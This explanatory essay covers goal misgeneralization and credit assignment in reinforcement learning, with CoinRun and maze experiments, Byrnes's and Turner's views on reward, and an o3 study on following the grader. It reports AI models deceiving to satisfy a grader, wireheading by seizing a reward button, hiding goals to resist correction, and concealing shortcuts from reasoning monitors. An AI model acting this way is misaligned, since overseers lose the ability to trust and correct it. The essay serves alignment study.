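Ambiguity in the reward is a property of the learner's experience, and it can lead to misassigned credit, which is an error in the learner's values. But the learner may happen to credit the right concept despite an ambiguous history. It can also misassign credit when the history is clear, for instance because it has no concept for the real cause.

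### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent to play it. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

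The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, which suggests that the coin had some influence.

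Moving the coin in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

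Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic rated the end of the level much higher than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. If credit had been divided equally between the coin and the end of the level, the coin would have received half the value. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever substitute is simpler to recognise or appears more often.

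The policy and the critic had learned different things. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall.

This limits what we can conclude from CoinRun about Byrnes's argument. A PPO agent uses its critic only in training and does not plan with it. An agent that planned with this critic would have stopped at the wall. The experiment shows that a critic can assign value to the wrong feature and that a competent agent can pursue the wrong goal, but it does not show that the misplaced value caused the wrong goal.

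### When a means keeps its value

Credit can also be right when the agent learns it and wrong later. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

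Language models may have already learned such values before they start a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door, but keys also changed its behaviour when they had no use. One conjecture in the paper is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

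A similar mistake can occur in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that played Atari games for rewards learned by another network. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The network rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. This was reward misspecification, because the agent had correctly learned what earned its reward, but the cause was much the same, since the network had credited a step toward success as if it were success.

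### How rare the exceptions can be

Moving a few coins was enough in CoinRun, but it will not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose a mouse can earn at most 1 per maze by finding cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops when the score is that close to the best, it may well produce this mouse.

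In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the exceptions made up about 10% of levels in two kinds of maze and about 1% in a third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose training levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing levels where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that if this training comes close to its ideal result, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

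Real training fell short of the ideal but still helped. In the maze with the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels were exceptions. The most advanced method, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three mazes even when only 0.001% of levels were exceptions. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests.

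The remedy requires exceptions that the agent can train on and a reward that is correct when they occur. Both requirements are reasonable in the cheese example, but the second fails for lies that nobody can detect, because a supervisor cannot penalise them.

Another possibility is to show the agent the exceptions without telling it which feature matters. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no information about reward on those levels.

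### Which feature takes the value

When two features always occur together, the network's tendencies influence which one gets the credit. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these tendencies in agents that searched mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on one object followed by another, then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects.

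The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs that Brown and Young had set aside for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in their maze, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature will matter more.

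Goals from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. This resembles Kamin's blocking effect, and Brown and Young model it with a rule inspired by Rescorla's work on conditioning. As in the linear rule, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, but some features gain value faster than others.

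For example, suppose shape gains value four times as fast as colour, and training continues until the object's value is 1. An agent trained on a black cross gives 0.8 to the cross and 0.2 to black. If it then trains on a red cross, the cross already has 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is split four to one between the cross and red, so red gets only 0.04. Red would have got 0.2 if the agent had started with the red cross.

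This model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all the agents, including others trained with distracting objects, and predicted their choices better than any alternative tested. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect overall. The experiments used one kind of network in simple mazes, with one training run per agent, but they suggest that unintended goals may be predictable from an agent's training.

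### Would more experience correct the goal?

An agent that keeps learning should discover many of these mistakes for itself. If the CoinRun agent had continued to train on the test levels, it would have stopped earning reward for running past the coin to the wall, and the value it assigned to the wall would have fallen.

Byrnes accepts this. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he complains that people who work on language models see goal misgeneralization in too many places, because they picture a system that stops learning when its developers release it. An agent that learns all the time gets feedback on whatever it does and adjusts its values before the next attempt. He makes two exceptions:

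- **Irreversible actions.** If an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its own reward, the correction comes too late.
- **Things the agent deliberately never tries.** Someone who refuses an addictive drug never gets the reward that would change their mind. The result is like the hot stove effect, except that foresight keeps the person away instead of a bad experience.

With these exceptions, the argument predicts that an agent that learns continually will make mistakes in a few kinds of plan, rather than frequently. Some of these plans could do great harm the first time the agent tries them.

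More experience also helps only if it is of the right kind. A thousand more lies that the supervisor catches would not change the weights in the first table. Developers who see a problem can change the reward or the training tasks and restart training. Byrnes agrees that this works well now, but he expects it to fail once a system can foresee the change and plan around it, for example by hiding its goals.

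### Would a better world model correct it?

A better model of causes would prevent some mistakes. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that plays the video game Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent nearly always keeps its paddle level with the ball, but when researchers hide the opponent, the agent moves the wrong way and misses. An agent that knew the ball mattered and the opponent's paddle did not could avoid this.

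Byrnes would reply that an agent can know something is rewarding without wanting it, as in his cocaine example. An agent could know that the coin gives reward and the wall does not, and still prefer the wall.

Understanding what its designer meant would also not be enough to make the agent pursue it. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens reveal that they created humanity and intended people to eat their children. Even if the aliens could prove this, people would not start eating their children.

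The reply is weaker for agents like DreamerV3, whose critic learns from imagined experience and could lower its estimate of the wall's value before the agent runs past a coin. So how much a better world model helps depends on whether its predictions can change the agent's values, which designers can partly control.

### A different reading of the update

AI safety researcher Alex Turner doubts that reward should be seen as a goal at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward changes the agent by making it more likely to repeat, in similar situations, what it did before the reward came. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to have thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby" and to act on them. The person comes to want reward for its own sake only if thoughts about reward helped lead to the meal.

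Turner also points out that training for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks the goal.

This fits the CoinRun policy well. Running right had preceded every reward, so training strengthened it, and the agent kept running right even when that took it through the wall. Byrnes's account fits the critic better, because the critic did estimate reward but attached the estimate to the wrong feature.

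Both writers think an agent may not want what its reward measures, but they draw different conclusions. Byrnes treats a gap between value and reward as one of the two ways alignment can fail. Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and to ask instead what kinds of thinking each reward will strengthen. In 2023 he added a note that his essay is about methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not use a world model, so it does not directly cover the planning agents that worry Byrnes.

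### Language models and imitation

Byrnes thinks his argument applies less to today's language models, because they first learn to predict human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes about 99% of their competent behaviour to this imitation. As an illustration, he guesses that a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after reinforcement learning. By these guesses, imitation multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and later training multiplies it by 300.

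Reward then mostly selects among habits the model picked up from people. The kindness people show in writing does not usually turn into betrayal when circumstances change, so a model that imitates it will probably stay kind too. Byrnes expects this protection to weaken as reinforcement learning shapes more of the model's behavior.

There is some evidence that it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was following its developers' wishes or its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

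To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

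| Version of the model | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise if the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model also became more likely to follow the grader on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although the trend varied between tests. These results do not show whether the model pursues approval as an end or as a means to something else, and safety training might have changed them.

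The grader's judgment has the same advantage as "getting caught lying", because it fits every reward the model has received. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that a wider range of training tasks would remove this tendency. A model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on all of them.

Turner now takes the possibility more seriously. He once assumed that an agent would come to care about other things before it knew what reward was, but language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still distinguishes cheating on a task, which is common, from wanting the reward signal itself, for which he sees little evidence.

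### When accurate credit is unwanted

The reward signal itself is the most exact predictor of reward, so the value "it is good when the reward signal is on" is consistent with everything an agent has experienced. An agent with this value would want to take control of the signal. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire.

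Suppose a person presses a button to give a robot a reward of 1 for each piece of rubbish it puts away. The robot considers two plans for the day.

| Plan | Value if tidying has the credit | Value if the signal has the credit | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put away 50 pieces of rubbish | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Seize the button and press it 1,000 times | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The robot that credits the signal correctly predicts the reward from both plans. The other robot's prediction for the button is off by 1,000, but the designer would much prefer that robot.

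Byrnes argues that an agent will find wireheading very attractive if its values come to predict reward perfectly, but is by definition not inner-aligned if they don't. He concludes that designers should judge an update by whether it brings the agent's values closer to the ones they intended.

A wireheading agent could also be dangerous, because it might expect people to take the button back and so have a reason to stop them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a more general danger: an agent's motives may come to fit its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's errors, for example by forcing people to give it good ratings.

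Correct credit goes to whatever produces the reward, but the designer wants it to go to whatever the reward was supposed to stand for. In CoinRun both are the coin, so more accurate credit would have fixed the agent's goal. The two differ when the agent can get the reward without doing what it was for. If the supervisor in the first example misses half of the lies, the only weights that fit the rewards are 0 for lying and −1 for getting caught, so more data leads the system away from honesty.

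An agent that never tries the button may never learn to value the signal. The mathematical guarantees that a learner will find the highest reward assume that it explores everything, and Turner notes that no real agent does. He adds that a robot that already values tidying has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could turn it into a robot that no longer tidies.

An agent that valued the wrong thing would have the same reason to avoid being corrected. Byrnes therefore describes a risky transition during training. At first, the agent is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its values. By the time it can interfere, it needs to want people to be able to make those changes, and he knows of no reliable way to ensure this.

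He thinks one promising approach is to base rewards partly on what the agent is thinking, so that a plan to deceive could bring a penalty even if nobody would ever detect the lie. He expects many versions of this to fail. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows one way they could, because shortcuts appeared less often in the model's reasoning but the model kept using them.
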